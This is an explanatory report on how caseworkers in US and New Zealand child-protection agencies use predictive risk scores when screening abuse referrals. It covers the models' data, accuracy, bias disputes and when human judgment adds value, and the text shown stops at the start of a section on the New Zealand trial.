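# Human review of algorithmic risk flags in child protection: when caseworker discretion improves outcomes

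## How a report of suspected abuse is screened, and where the risk score enters

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive more than four million referrals, or reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, each year. Agency staff either screen each referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. Since 2016, a number of counties have shown these staff a risk score, though the staff still make the decision. The score, in most places a number from 1 to 20, comes from a predictive risk model, which is a statistical model fitted to past administrative records. It represents the chance of a removal, meaning that the child will leave home for foster care, within the next two years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first to use such a score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family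 Screening Tool*. A team led by Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand developed the county's model. Most of the evidence on how workers use these scores comes from counties in Pennsylvania and Colorado, and New Zealand has contributed a simulated trial.

### From the call to the visit

Professionals who meet children through their work made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies screened in during the 2023 federal fiscal year, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). Police and other legal staff made 21.4 percent of all screened-in reports and schools made 21.1 percent, both well ahead of medical staff. State laws require most of these professionals to report a suspicion, and Kentucky requires every adult to do so (Downs and Barbee, *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools*, 2025).

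The process after a call differs by county. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it in one large county in the western United States. A hotline worker records the caller's account and opens a referral in the case management system, which a hotline supervisor then reviews. The supervisor sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to the caseworker on duty or the police, and closes calls unrelated to abuse or neglect or passes them to another office. State law requires a full screening under certain conditions, such as a child under six in the home or two screened-out referrals in the past year. The supervisor and a colleague decide how to handle referrals that meet none of these conditions, which make up roughly a quarter of all hotline calls.

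The rest go to a screening team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who do this a few times a month on top of their main jobs. The team has one hour for up to four referrals. It reads the caller's account, looks up earlier referrals and their outcomes, and checks criminal and other court records. It then decides whether to screen the referral out, offer an informal family assessment, or open a formal investigation. If it screens the referral in, it also decides whether a caseworker must see the child within three days or five. When the hour runs out on a busy day, the supervisor decides the remaining referrals alone.

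The risk score enters at this meeting. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran the randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (2026), one participant reads the whole allegation aloud before anyone opens the score. Allegheny has no such meeting; a call screener and a supervisor handle the referral, and the office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Neither county gives the score to the investigator who later visits the family, so the investigator's conclusions are largely independent of it.

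The investigator talks to the child, the parents and the person who called. In the western county, the investigator has 60 days to decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, agencies call the allegation substantiated. A substantiated allegation on the formal track usually puts the adult on a state registry that can bar them from certain jobs. The agency may offer or require services. It usually has to go to court to remove a child, and in extreme cases it asks the court to end the parents' rights. When a report is screened out, the family often never learns that anyone called.

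### Little time, partial information and too few investigators

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. The teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, compared with the 15 minutes each that four referrals an hour would allow. Three minutes went to the family's history, four and a half to the new report and just under three to the first round of deliberation. Some referrals took a minute and one took 40. Callers left out key details or did not know them, and parents in the middle of a divorce made claims that nobody in the room could check. When a family had a long history, the team had to work out which of many old entries mattered to the new allegation. The people doing this work are often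 new to it, as caseworkers nationally average less than two years in their positions, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*.

Agencies could not visit every family reported to them. They received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's analysis of the federal data. Many referrals are screened out for reasons other than staffing, because they contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong to another agency. But agencies are short of staff even for the families they accept. Washington State requires a caseworker to see a child in an emergency report within 24 hours. Caseworkers met that deadline for 81.3 percent of such children in the state's 2023 fiscal year, according to the Washington State Department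 of Children, Youth, and Families' *Timely CPS Response*.

### Two ways to be wrong

A screener can close a referral on a child who is in danger, or send an investigator to a family that did not need one. News coverage tends to focus on the first error. The Children's Bureau estimates that about 2,000 children died from abuse and neglect in fiscal 2023. Grimon and Mills calculated from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children whom the state confirmed as victims for the first time had appeared in an earlier referral that nobody investigated. In Kentucky, dozens of children died or nearly died after the state had screened out reports about them, according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026). The California and Kentucky findings show that the agencies had an earlier chance to investigate, but not that a good screener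 would have done so, because the earlier referral may have concerned something minor or given the screener nothing to work with.

The harm from a needless investigation is harder to see. Haim and Vaithianathan describe such investigations as burdensome and often stigmatising, and they worry about agencies that mistake poverty for neglect. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that about 37 percent of American children go through an investigation of some kind before adulthood. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) argued that removing too many children overloads caseworkers and makes them less likely to find the few in real danger. Needless investigations also take up caseworkers' time, so they can harm other children in the same way.

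Needless investigations can't reliably be counted from their results. Agencies found 15.8 percent of the children who received a response in fiscal 2024 to be victims, but the rest can't all be counted as false alarms. Another 13.9 percent went through an "alternative response", a track on which nobody rules on the allegation, and Child Welfare Monitor points to research in which a mere report to the hotline predicted later reports almost as well as a substantiated one did. Screened-out families have no finding at all, because the agency learns what an investigation would find only where it carries one out. Statisticians call this gap selective labels.

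With a fixed number of investigators, an agency that investigates more readily will catch more children in danger but also disturb more families unnecessarily. Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to investigate more readily because a child's death brings bad publicity and political pressure. But the national share of referrals screened in fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024. Changing the threshold for investigation only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, an agency has to sort referrals better, redirecting visits from families that don't need them to children it would otherwise miss. This is the argument for a risk score, as it was for several earlier methods.

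### Judgment, then checklists, then models

Agencies first relied on the unaided judgment of individual workers, and later on teams, which tend to predict risk somewhat better. Allegheny used no assessment tool before 2016. Its screeners had to review the county's records on a family, but they did not have time to read and make sense of them all, and decisions varied from screener to screener. By the county's account, they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures depend on a risk ranking, so they measure disagreement with the ranking as well as screeners' errors.

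By then, most agencies had turned to checklists. The most common is Structured Decision Making, and about two thirds of states use a version of its risk tool. The worker answers standard questions about the family, and the tool adds and deducts points to reach a risk level. Related forms cover other decisions, including hotline screening. Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake* requires the worker to complete the intake form for every report before the end of the shift, and a supervisor to approve any report that does not meet the criteria.

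A checklist has to be short enough to fill in quickly, so it leaves things out, and its answers are still the worker's own impressions. Agencies also tend to use the same point values everywhere without checking them against local cases. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, which the legislature's oversight committee adopted in October 2026, lists common critiques of the state's intake process, including that it does not link repeated reports and does not distinguish poverty from neglect. Written criteria do not guarantee consistency either. Wisconsin's agencies set response times by whether "danger threats" are present, and the results vary widely across the state, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Access Response Time Pilot*.

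A predictive risk model uses hundreds of items already in the agency's records, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, instead of a questionnaire. Researchers in California compared such a model with the Structured Decision Making risk assessment by looking at equally large groups of children whom each method rated at very high risk. In the model's group, 74.9 percent of children later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent in the assessment's group. Agencies later substantiated an allegation for 33.0 percent of the model's group and 12.8 percent of the assessment's. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports these results in defence of its own tool, and the lead researcher, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, belonged to the team that won the contract to build that tool. The foster care comparison also favours the California model because it was patterned on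 Allegheny's, which predicts removal. The difference in substantiated allegations is harder to explain this way.

### Scores, flags and defaults

A risk flag is an alert or label that the software attaches to a referral when the referral's score passes a threshold. Agencies differ in what they ask staff to do once a score or flag appears, and these differences matter more than the word "review" suggests.

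| Form of review | What staff have to do | If nobody acts against the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optional score | Nothing; they may open it or leave it | The worker's own decision stands |
| Mandatory look | Open the score, or acknowledge the flag, before the final decision | The worker's own decision stands |
| Default the worker can change | Change the preselected answer if they disagree | The default stands |
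| Default with supervisor approval | Get a supervisor to change it | The default stands |

The county in Grimon and Mills's trial encouraged its teams to consult the score but left them free to ignore it. Douglas County told the teams that had the score to open it after their first discussion and then factor it into the final decision. For Allegheny's highest-scoring referrals, the software preselects "screen in," and an intake supervisor can override that. An override is any decision against the flag or default. A distracted or hurried worker ends up with the model's decision under a default, but with their own judgment under the other two arrangements.

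In all four forms, a person makes the final decision, largely for legal reasons. Federal law sets a minimum definition of abuse and neglect that states build on: a "recent act or failure to act" by a parent or caretaker that results in death or serious harm, or one that presents "an imminent risk of serious harm". The legal test therefore concerns what the caller says has happened. The score mostly summarises history, and the Colorado models do not use the current allegation at all. Before the trial, trainers in Grimon and Mills's county gave workers two examples of this mismatch. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse will probably score low, yet state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition. Grimon and Mills considered letting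 the score alone decide in the trial, but judged this legally and practically infeasible.

History is still relevant to the decision because, as Haim and Vaithianathan point out, judging whether a child is at risk and whether the agency can do anything about it always involves some forecast of how the parents will behave. The law also allows more discretion in some places than in others. Pennsylvania lets counties use discretion on "general protective" referrals, the category for less serious neglect, and Allegheny County built its tool for these.

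### When the pair does better

Discretion lets a worker correct a score that is wrong about a family, but it also lets the worker make things worse through automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a screener closes a report of a fresh injury because the score is 2. Algorithm aversion means disregarding the output even where it is informative. A screener who dismisses a score of 19 because the caller sounded vague, without asking what produced the score, may be doing this.

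When a score conflicted with their own view, the caseworkers whom Eiermann and colleagues recorded usually discounted it, saying that the model gave too much weight to the past or did not account for the family's present situation. The second complaint was accurate, since the model could not use the contents of the report. Whether the caseworkers were right to keep their decisions depends on what later happened to the children. A count of overrides does not include those outcomes, so it cannot distinguish aversion to the algorithm from good judgment.

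The question is under what conditions a worker and a risk score together protect children better, and disturb fewer families needlessly, than either would alone. Researchers call this result complementarity. Trials can settle whether workers do better with the score than without it by providing it to some workers, or for some families, and withholding it for others. Grimon and Mills did this in Colorado, and *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with supervisors in Northampton County. Comparing the pair with the score alone is harder, because the Colorado researchers could not test a score that decides alone, and its results have to be estimated.

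## What the score is computed from, and what the worker knows besides

What a worker can add to a risk score depends on what the score already contains. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the work on both the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and the model that Grimon and Mills tested in Colorado, so the two have much in common.

### From case records to a probability

Allegheny County has kept a data warehouse since 1998 that links a person's records across its agencies. When a referral comes in, the screener confirms who belongs on it, and the software looks up every child, parent and alleged perpetrator. According to the developers' 2019 methodology report for the county's Department of Human Services, version 2 of the tool used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. Typical inputs are the number of referrals about the child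 in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail over the past year, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. Some inputs are less obvious, such as whether the call came in before noon.

The developers fitted this version to referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. Each row of data covered one child on one referral, with 451 variables and a record of what happened to the child up to July 2016. They had 82,211 rows but used only the 45,801 in which the agency had screened the child in. A court will rarely remove a child whose family nobody has visited, so the other rows are poor evidence of how dangerous those homes were. But the county applies the model to all its neglect referrals, including the kind that screeners used to close, which creates a selective labels problem.

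Both the Allegheny and the Colorado models are regularised logistic regressions. Logistic regression multiplies each variable x by a weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

When a model has hundreds of variables, the weights that best fit past cases also fit chance patterns in them, so they predict new cases poorly. These tools use LASSO, a regularised form of logistic regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets the weight of any variable that contributes little to exactly zero. In Allegheny, 126 variables kept a weight. On the 30 percent of cases that the developers had held back for testing, the AUC was 0.76. This means that the model gives a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care a higher risk than a randomly chosen child who did not about three times in four. Ordinary logistic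 regression had an AUC of 0.64. Two more complex methods, which combine many decision trees, did no better than LASSO, and the developers preferred LASSO partly because a plain list of weights is easier to check and repair.

They had reported a slightly higher AUC for Version 1, between 0.77 and 0.78, but later found it was overstated. Some children in the test data had siblings in the fitting data, which made the test too easy. For Version 2, they kept all the children on a referral in the same dataset.

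The Colorado developers had fewer kinds of records but many more cases, about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014 from the trial county and others across the state. Their model uses several hundred variables on demographics, household members' past contact with child protection and some social services data. Most of its predictive power comes from the past contact. Its AUC is also 0.76. Grimon and Mills call this slightly better than Allegheny's, citing a figure of 0.72 for Allegheny from an internal county report, which is lower than the developers' published figure. These differences are small and depend on the model version and the test cases, so it's probably safest to treat the two models as about equally accurate.

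### From a probability to a number on the screen

Both tools show a score from 1 to 20 as their main result, rather than the predicted probability. To set the scores, the developers sort all the child-referrals in a reference set by predicted probability and divide the list into twenty equal groups, numbered from lowest to highest. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted risk falls in the top five percent of that set, not that removal is certain or even likely. In Colorado, the chance of removal is below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15, and 48 percent for a score of 20.

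These scores are easy to misread because risk does not rise in proportion to them. About 14 of every 100 children who score 15 will enter foster care within two years, and the risk at 20 is more than three times as high. The Colorado screen showed the predicted probability in a corner, and workers knew that risk did not rise in a straight line, but Grimon and Mills found that the teams seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 score.

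The software computes a score for each child, and a referral often names several children. The Colorado screen lists each child's score and emphasises the highest. Allegheny's screeners see only the highest score, or a "high-risk" label instead if that score is above 17 and the referral includes a young enough child. The top three scores cover 15 percent of child-referrals, but about 24 percent of referrals met the Version 2 rule for the label, mainly because one high-scoring child is enough. In the test data, 47.6 percent of the referrals that would have received the label led to a foster care placement within two years. These accounted for 53.7 percent of all referrals that led to placement in that period, so the label is informative, but relying on it alone would have missed nearly half of them.

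### Why Allegheny stopped predicting repeat calls

Version 1 of the Allegheny tool contained two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted re-referral, meaning that someone would report a screened-out child again within two years. The screener saw the highest score across both models and all the children. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screen showed 15 without indicating that it was a re-referral score.

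The developers dropped the re-referral model in Version 2 for several reasons. Repeat calls often come from custody disputes, or from several people calling about one problem, and neither implies serious abuse. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so a model that predicts referrals tends to overrepresent Black children. Screeners who reviewed calls with high re-referral scores often did not think the calls needed an investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of children's injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the removal score.

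The county has kept revising the tool, replacing Version 1 with Version 2 at the end of 2018. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) reports that Version 3 took over in July 2019 and was still the most recent in April 2024. Outside auditors who received the weights in use in July 2021 called that model "Version 2.1", but they chose the label themselves, so it may be the same model as Version 3. Version 3 is the latest version identified in research on the tool, and in October 2026 the county's website described the tool as in use without naming a version.

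### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Removal has its own weakness as a target because it is an action by the agency. Whether a child enters foster care depends on how much danger the child is in, whether somebody called, whether a screener sent an investigator, what the investigator thought of the home, and what a judge decided. If an agency has for years removed children more readily from families on public benefits than from equally dangerous families with private means, a model fitted to its records will give benefits a positive weight. New screeners will then see higher scores for families on benefits, and the effect of the agency's past practice will look like a fact about the families.

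The Allegheny developers concede that there are "valid concerns" that such a model may predict the response of institutions rather than the underlying risk to children. They use removal anyway because nobody can observe true rates of maltreatment. Grimon and Mills give a similar reason for Colorado, where the developers considered removal one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. Less defensibly, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services tells the public on its website that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The model predicts foster care placement, and how closely placement tracks harm is disputed.

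The developers responded by checking the scores against records the agency did not create. They linked the referrals to data from the children's hospital that treats most of the county's children. After a high-risk referral, the odds that a child would come to the hospital with an injury were 1.73 times the odds after other referrals. The ratio was 1.46 for injuries classed as abusive in the hospital data and 1.71 for suicide-related visits. As a placebo test, they looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found a ratio of 1.23, which could have been due to chance. They concluded that the tool picks out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

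The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The score is linked less strongly with abusive injury than with injury in general, the reverse of what one would hope. Among non-Black children, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, clearly above chance and slightly higher than their 1.60 for abusive injury. The score may partly reflect poor health or heavy hospital use rather than maltreatment. The developers also found that the chance of a later death or near-death serious enough for a state-mandated review rose with the score, though by less than one in 10,000 per point.

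Colorado provides better evidence. Grimon and Mills obtained statewide hospital records that the model's developers never had, and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index. Among children whose scores the screening teams could not see, higher scores also went with more harm on the index, across ethnic and income groups. The scores can't have produced this pattern by changing who got investigated, because nobody had acted on them. The objection seems to weaken the claim that the score measures danger, but not to defeat it. Children with high scores come to more harm on average, but that doesn't show that any two families with the same score are equally dangerous.

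The problem could also grow over time, because a score that influences which families the agency investigates also influences which families can lose a child, and those removals become the data for the next version. Allegheny limits this by keeping the score from investigators, but they can recommend removal only for families referred to them by screeners, who do see the score.

### Choices that the accuracy figures do not settle

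The most detailed outside critique is *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2023) for the American Civil Liberties Union. Allegheny County gave them the model's weights and de-identified data similar to the data used for Version 2. They argue that the developers presented policy decisions as technical ones.

One of these decisions is to show only the highest score. The auditors imagine a household with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk label for the household. The county's reason is that its staff must assess every child on a referral, whichever one the caller named. But a screener who sees one number cannot tell which child produced it, and so can't judge whether it is relevant to the call. The Colorado screen avoids that problem with no obvious drawback.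 The auditors also point out that the developers measured accuracy child by child, whereas the county gives one result per household, and the tool sometimes did worse when measured by household.

The auditors also rebuilt the model without certain groups of variables. The full model had an AUC of 0.739 on their data. Removing either the juvenile probation records or the "ever in" variables lowered it to 0.737. The "ever in" variables record whether a person has ever been in jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago and whatever the result of the case. Neither change had much effect on overall accuracy, but without the probation records, the share of families with a probation history who got the high-risk label would have fallen by more than 10 percent.

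This is possible because the AUC averages over all pairs of children, so it can stay almost the same while individual scores change. When two models are equally accurate but treat different families as risky, accuracy can't be the reason for choosing between them. Somebody has to decide whether a parent's teenage probation record should count, and the auditors think that decision should be made publicly. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

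### Disability data

The sharpest dispute of this kind concerns disability. Allegheny's tool has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to people with disabilities. Version 2.1 contained three variables on use of behavioural health services. The auditors found pairs of people in the data who matched on every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. The score was up to three points higher when there was such a record. Only public services report to the data warehouse, so it has no record of a parent's visits to a private therapist.

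Several people filed civil rights complaints in 2022, and lawyers at the United States Justice Department began looking into the tool, according to *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023). The county replied that the disability data are "predictive of the outcomes", that parents with disabilities may need additional support, and that it had sometimes removed such data when it updated the tool. It justified counting the federal payments by saying that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse.

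That last reason has some force, but it concerns children's disabilities, not their parents'. For parents, the reply is weakened by the proxy problem, because the outcome being predicted is removal. A 2012 federal report noted that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. At rates like that, a parent's disability will predict removal whether or not disabled parents hurt their children more often. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota researcher on disability and child welfare, says there is no evidence that they do. She told reporters that an algorithm should be based on what parents do, not on traits they cannot change.

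The developers seem to have removed the data for technical reasons, not in response to the concern. The 2019 methodology report says they dropped the benefits records and most of the behavioural health fields because the source systems had changed their formats, and that they were working to restore the behavioural health fields. According to the ACLU audit, the tool was using diagnoses again by 2023. The county also told the Associated Press that it had removed birth records, but Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, still listed the birth record among its inputs a year later.

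The case that drew the most attention shows how hard it is for a family to find out what the score did. *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a 2023 Associated Press story carried by Youth Today, describes Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities. Their baby daughter stopped taking her bottle, they took her to hospital with dehydration, and the county placed her in foster care. They suspect the tool played a part, but the county will not disclose their score. The investigator would not have seen it either, so at most it affected the decision to investigate. A hospital's report of a malnourished infant might well have led to an investigation without any score.

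Colorado's developers left disability, race and ethnicity out of their model, which still reached an AUC of 0.76. Colorado's and Allegheny's models draw on different records, so the comparison is imperfect. But Colorado's result and the auditors' rebuilt models together suggest that Allegheny could drop the disability variables and lose very little accuracy.

### What the worker has besides

Almost everything in the score is also available to the worker. Grimon and Mills report that Colorado's workers could look up nearly all of the model's inputs themselves, and Allegheny's tool uses only records that its screeners can open. The score adds a way of weighing this information. The developers set the weights using tens of thousands of cases with known outcomes. After making a recommendation, Allegheny's screeners learned what became of the family only in a few cases where a child died or nearly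 died, so they had little chance to find out which of their instincts were good. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the tool is meant to help with referrals where the call is inconclusive and the screener faces hundreds of items of background data.

The worker has the caller's account. Colorado's model lacks it because the text of new referrals never reaches the state servers where the model runs. Allegheny's developers added the allegation in Version 2, partly because screeners relied on it so heavily, but only as a set of categories. These can show that a referral concerns a caregiver's substance abuse, but not that the caller found a toddler alone with an unconscious father, or that the caller was repeating something a neighbour had heard. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, researchers who watched Allegheny's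 screeners found that they used such details to form a causal story about the family, which they then used to decide how far to trust the score.

The worker may also hear about changes that are not yet in any database, such as a violent partner moving out last week or a grandmother moving in. Old case notes may show what the agency has already tried and whether it worked. Allegheny's Version 2 includes the number of times in the past 548 days that the agency opened a case on a household member. Each case counts the same whether the parents finished treatment and recovered or refused to answer the door.

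The worker's information can still be unreliable. A caller may be lying, and a team may attach too much importance to a vivid detail. Workers also have trouble telling how much of what they know is already covered by the score. Colorado's workers knew what kinds of records the model used but were not told why a particular score was high. The developers had agreed with the county not to disclose which variables were given a weight. Officials may not know either. A spokeswoman for Larimer County, which Allegheny's summary of the research names as the trial county, told the Associated Press that the county did not have the variables and weights because they were part of code developed in Auckland. Some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to work out what changed the score.

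### High risk is not the same as a useful visit

The score also leaves open whether a visit would do any good. The expected benefit of investigating a family is the difference that the investigation makes:

benefit = (chance of harm without a visit) − (chance of harm with a visit)

Suppose an agency has one free investigator and two families to choose between. In the first family, the chance of serious harm is 40 percent, but the agency has already visited four times, the parents have used every service it offers, and another visit would lower the chance only to 38 percent. In the second, the chance is 15 percent, but the mother has just lost her childcare, and a visit that arranged a replacement would lower it to 5 percent. A ranking by risk would send the investigator to the first family, even though visiting the second would reduce the chance of serious harm by five times as much.

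A family's risk limits how much a visit can help, since a visit can't prevent harm that was never going to happen, so a risk score is useful for finding families to leave alone. High scores are a poorer guide to which families would benefit, because they often reflect a long history with the agency, which may mean the agency has already tried what it has to offer.

Allegheny's model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child if the agency investigates, so it partly forecasts the agency's own action. A high score could therefore indicate that an investigation will have consequences, but the model contains no information on whether those consequences are good for the child.

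*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that child protection algorithms concentrate on families' deficits and overlook their strengths. One study in that review found tools that used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when the same information could have helped to assess whether the agency's interventions worked. In *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (2023), Samant, Shemtov and colleagues doubt that investigations, most of which end without a finding of maltreatment, do much good. If they were right in general, better targeting would achieve little. But in the Colorado trial, children's hospital admissions for injury fell, which suggests that at least some investigations help when they reach the right families.

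A model could in principle predict how much a visit would help. Its developers would need to know what happened to similar families with and without a visit, and existing records can't show this because screeners chose whom to visit for reasons that also affect the outcome. Assigning visits at random among borderline referrals would solve the problem, but few agencies would want to defend that after a child's death. Allegheny has considered showing screeners separate scores for different outcomes, which would tell them more about the risks but not what a visit would change. For now, workers have to judge that themselves. Grimon and Mills think workers in their trial did so, which would explain why children's outcomes improved although the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

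### When two judgments beat one

Even if the worker and the score both estimate the same thing, a child's risk, a simple condition determines when combining them helps. Suppose both are right on average but make errors in individual cases. Let s1 be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the worker's errors, s2 that of the score's errors, and r the correlation between them. An r of 0 means the worker's errors are unrelated to the score's, while an r close to 1 means the two tend to be wrong about the same families in the same direction.

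Now take a weighted average of the two judgments, with weight w on the worker and 1 − w on the score. The variance of its error, which is the average squared error, is:

w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

The weight that makes this as small as possible is w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2), and the error variance is then:

s1²s2²(1 − r²) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

In a made-up example, the worker is somewhat less accurate than the score, with s1 = 1.2 and s2 = 1.0. The worker alone has an error variance of 1.44, and the score alone has one of 1.00.

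| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the worker | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.09 |

If the worker's errors are unrelated to the score's, adding the worker's judgment to the score cuts the error variance by about two fifths, even though the worker is less accurate, because their errors often cancel out. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, adding the same worker's judgment barely reduces the variance, and giving the two equal weight is less accurate than using the score alone.

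The weighting matters at every correlation. If the worker's errors are unrelated to the score's, combining the two beats the score alone as long as the worker's view gets less than about 82 percent of the weight. If the correlation is 0.8, the limit falls to about 15 percent. So a worker who usually overrules the score can waste good independent information, and one whose errors mostly match the score's should hardly ever overrule it. Screeners can't tell from experience which situation they are in, particularly if nobody tells them how their past cases turned out.

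Real screening is more complicated than this. The decision is yes or no rather than an average, workers and scores can both err consistently in one direction, and a worker who is thinking about the benefit of a visit is estimating something other than what the score predicts. But the worker still has to bring information that the score lacks and give it about as much weight as it deserves.

The family's file is a poor source of information beyond the score. The score and a screener's impression of the old referrals draw on the same records, so any false report in them affects both. A screener who forms a bad impression from the file and then sees a score of 19 may feel that two independent sources agree. The current call is a better source, at least where the model doesn't use it. Colorado's practice of reading out the whole allegation before anyone opens the score lets the team form a view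 of the call before the number can influence it.

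## New Zealand: a halted newborn study and a simulated trial with social workers

The team behind the Allegheny and Colorado models first did this kind of work in New Zealand. The government's 2012 White Paper for Vulnerable Children proposed running a predictive risk model over existing government records so that professionals could step in before a child came to harm. According to the official *Final report on feasibility of using predictive risk modelling*, the proposal depended on a feasibility study and trials. The plan went beyond helping staff screen referrals, because a score above an agreed threshold would have brought a child to professionals' attention even if no one had called about the family.

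Researchers at the University of Auckland built the first model. Their report, *Vulnerable Children*, describes a score for each child at the start of any period in which the family received a main welfare benefit. The score was the probability that the child protection agency would substantiate abuse or neglect by the age of five, as it does for 5.4 percent of New Zealand children. The Ministry of Social Development then built a prototype that covered every child at birth, including children whose families had never claimed a benefit. Ballantyne's thesis *Not on My Watch!* (2021) describes how plans to test the newborn score became part of the proposals for a new database, the Vulnerable Kids' Information System.

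### The study that the minister stopped

When Anne Tolley became Minister for Social Development in late 2014, the first official advice she received was a briefing on how to test and trial the model (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, *Governing by the Algorithm*, 2022). The plans included an observational study of about 60,000 babies born in 2015. The ministry would have scored each baby, taken no action on the score, and checked two years later how many predictions had come true. Tolley refused, writing "not on my watch" on the papers and adding that these were children, not lab rats. Her note became public in July 2015.

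The study had a scientific reason to take no action. If a nurse visits a high-scoring family and the visits work, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The study would not have taken any service away from a family. But the ministry would have had a list of babies it believed to be in danger and withheld it for two years from people who could help them. The ministry also had the less troubling option of computing scores for children born several years earlier and looking up what had happened to them since, which is how developers normally test these models. A study of new babies would also have shown whether the score still worked on current data, but that seems too small a gain to justify withholding the list.

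The ministry had taken ethical advice. Tim Dare, a University of Auckland philosopher who was the ethicist on the team that built the first model, wrote an ethical review for the government in 2013. The Hub's *Predictive Modelling*, a government list of the papers, includes ethical reviews by three other people and a document on ethical issues for Māori. According to the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*, the ministry held that careful implementation could reduce the ethical concerns, or that they were "plausibly outweighed by the potential benefits of such modelling". This argument is reasonable for a score that leads to help, but it is weaker for the observational study, because the babies in it would have had none of the benefits.

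Critics also objected to the data. In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (2016), Emily Keddell, a social work academic at the University of Otago, questioned the model's use of substantiated abuse as the outcome to predict. She regards it as a poor proxy for actual abuse, because practice varies between workers and the findings do not match how often abuse occurs. A post on Reimagining Social Work, a blog by New Zealand social work academics, argued that some families meet more of the people who are likely to report them, such as families on benefits or with children at schools in poor areas that have their own social workers. The post accepted that poverty raises the risk of abuse but argued that referral figures probably overstate the effect.

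Interest in predictive risk modelling continued after the newborn study was halted. The government had asked a panel reviewing the child protection agency to explore it, and Werewolf's *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?* (2015) warned that algorithms could soon direct casework. By then the ministry was already testing a different use, in which a child would be scored only after a referral. Supporters have a stronger case for this use. NZ Initiative's *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, an opinion piece from a think tank, argues that workers have about ten minutes and a large volume of records for each decision, and that a score could reduce both needless investigations and the number of at-risk children who are missed.

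### How the researchers decided who had been right

The ministry called this work the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project. *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project* (Rea and Erasmus, 2017) describes the model and a trial with social workers. The agency at the time was Child, Youth and Family, since replaced by Oranga Tamariki, the Ministry for Children. In 2014 it received 211,516 notifications (referrals) concerning 100,725 children, nearly 69 percent of whom had an earlier notification. Social workers at a National Contact Centre handled about 60 percent of the decisions. Local committees of police, agency staff and Women's Refuge handled most of the rest, which were family violence cases that the police did not consider high risk. Screening a child in meant sending the case to a local office, which could still change the response or take no action.

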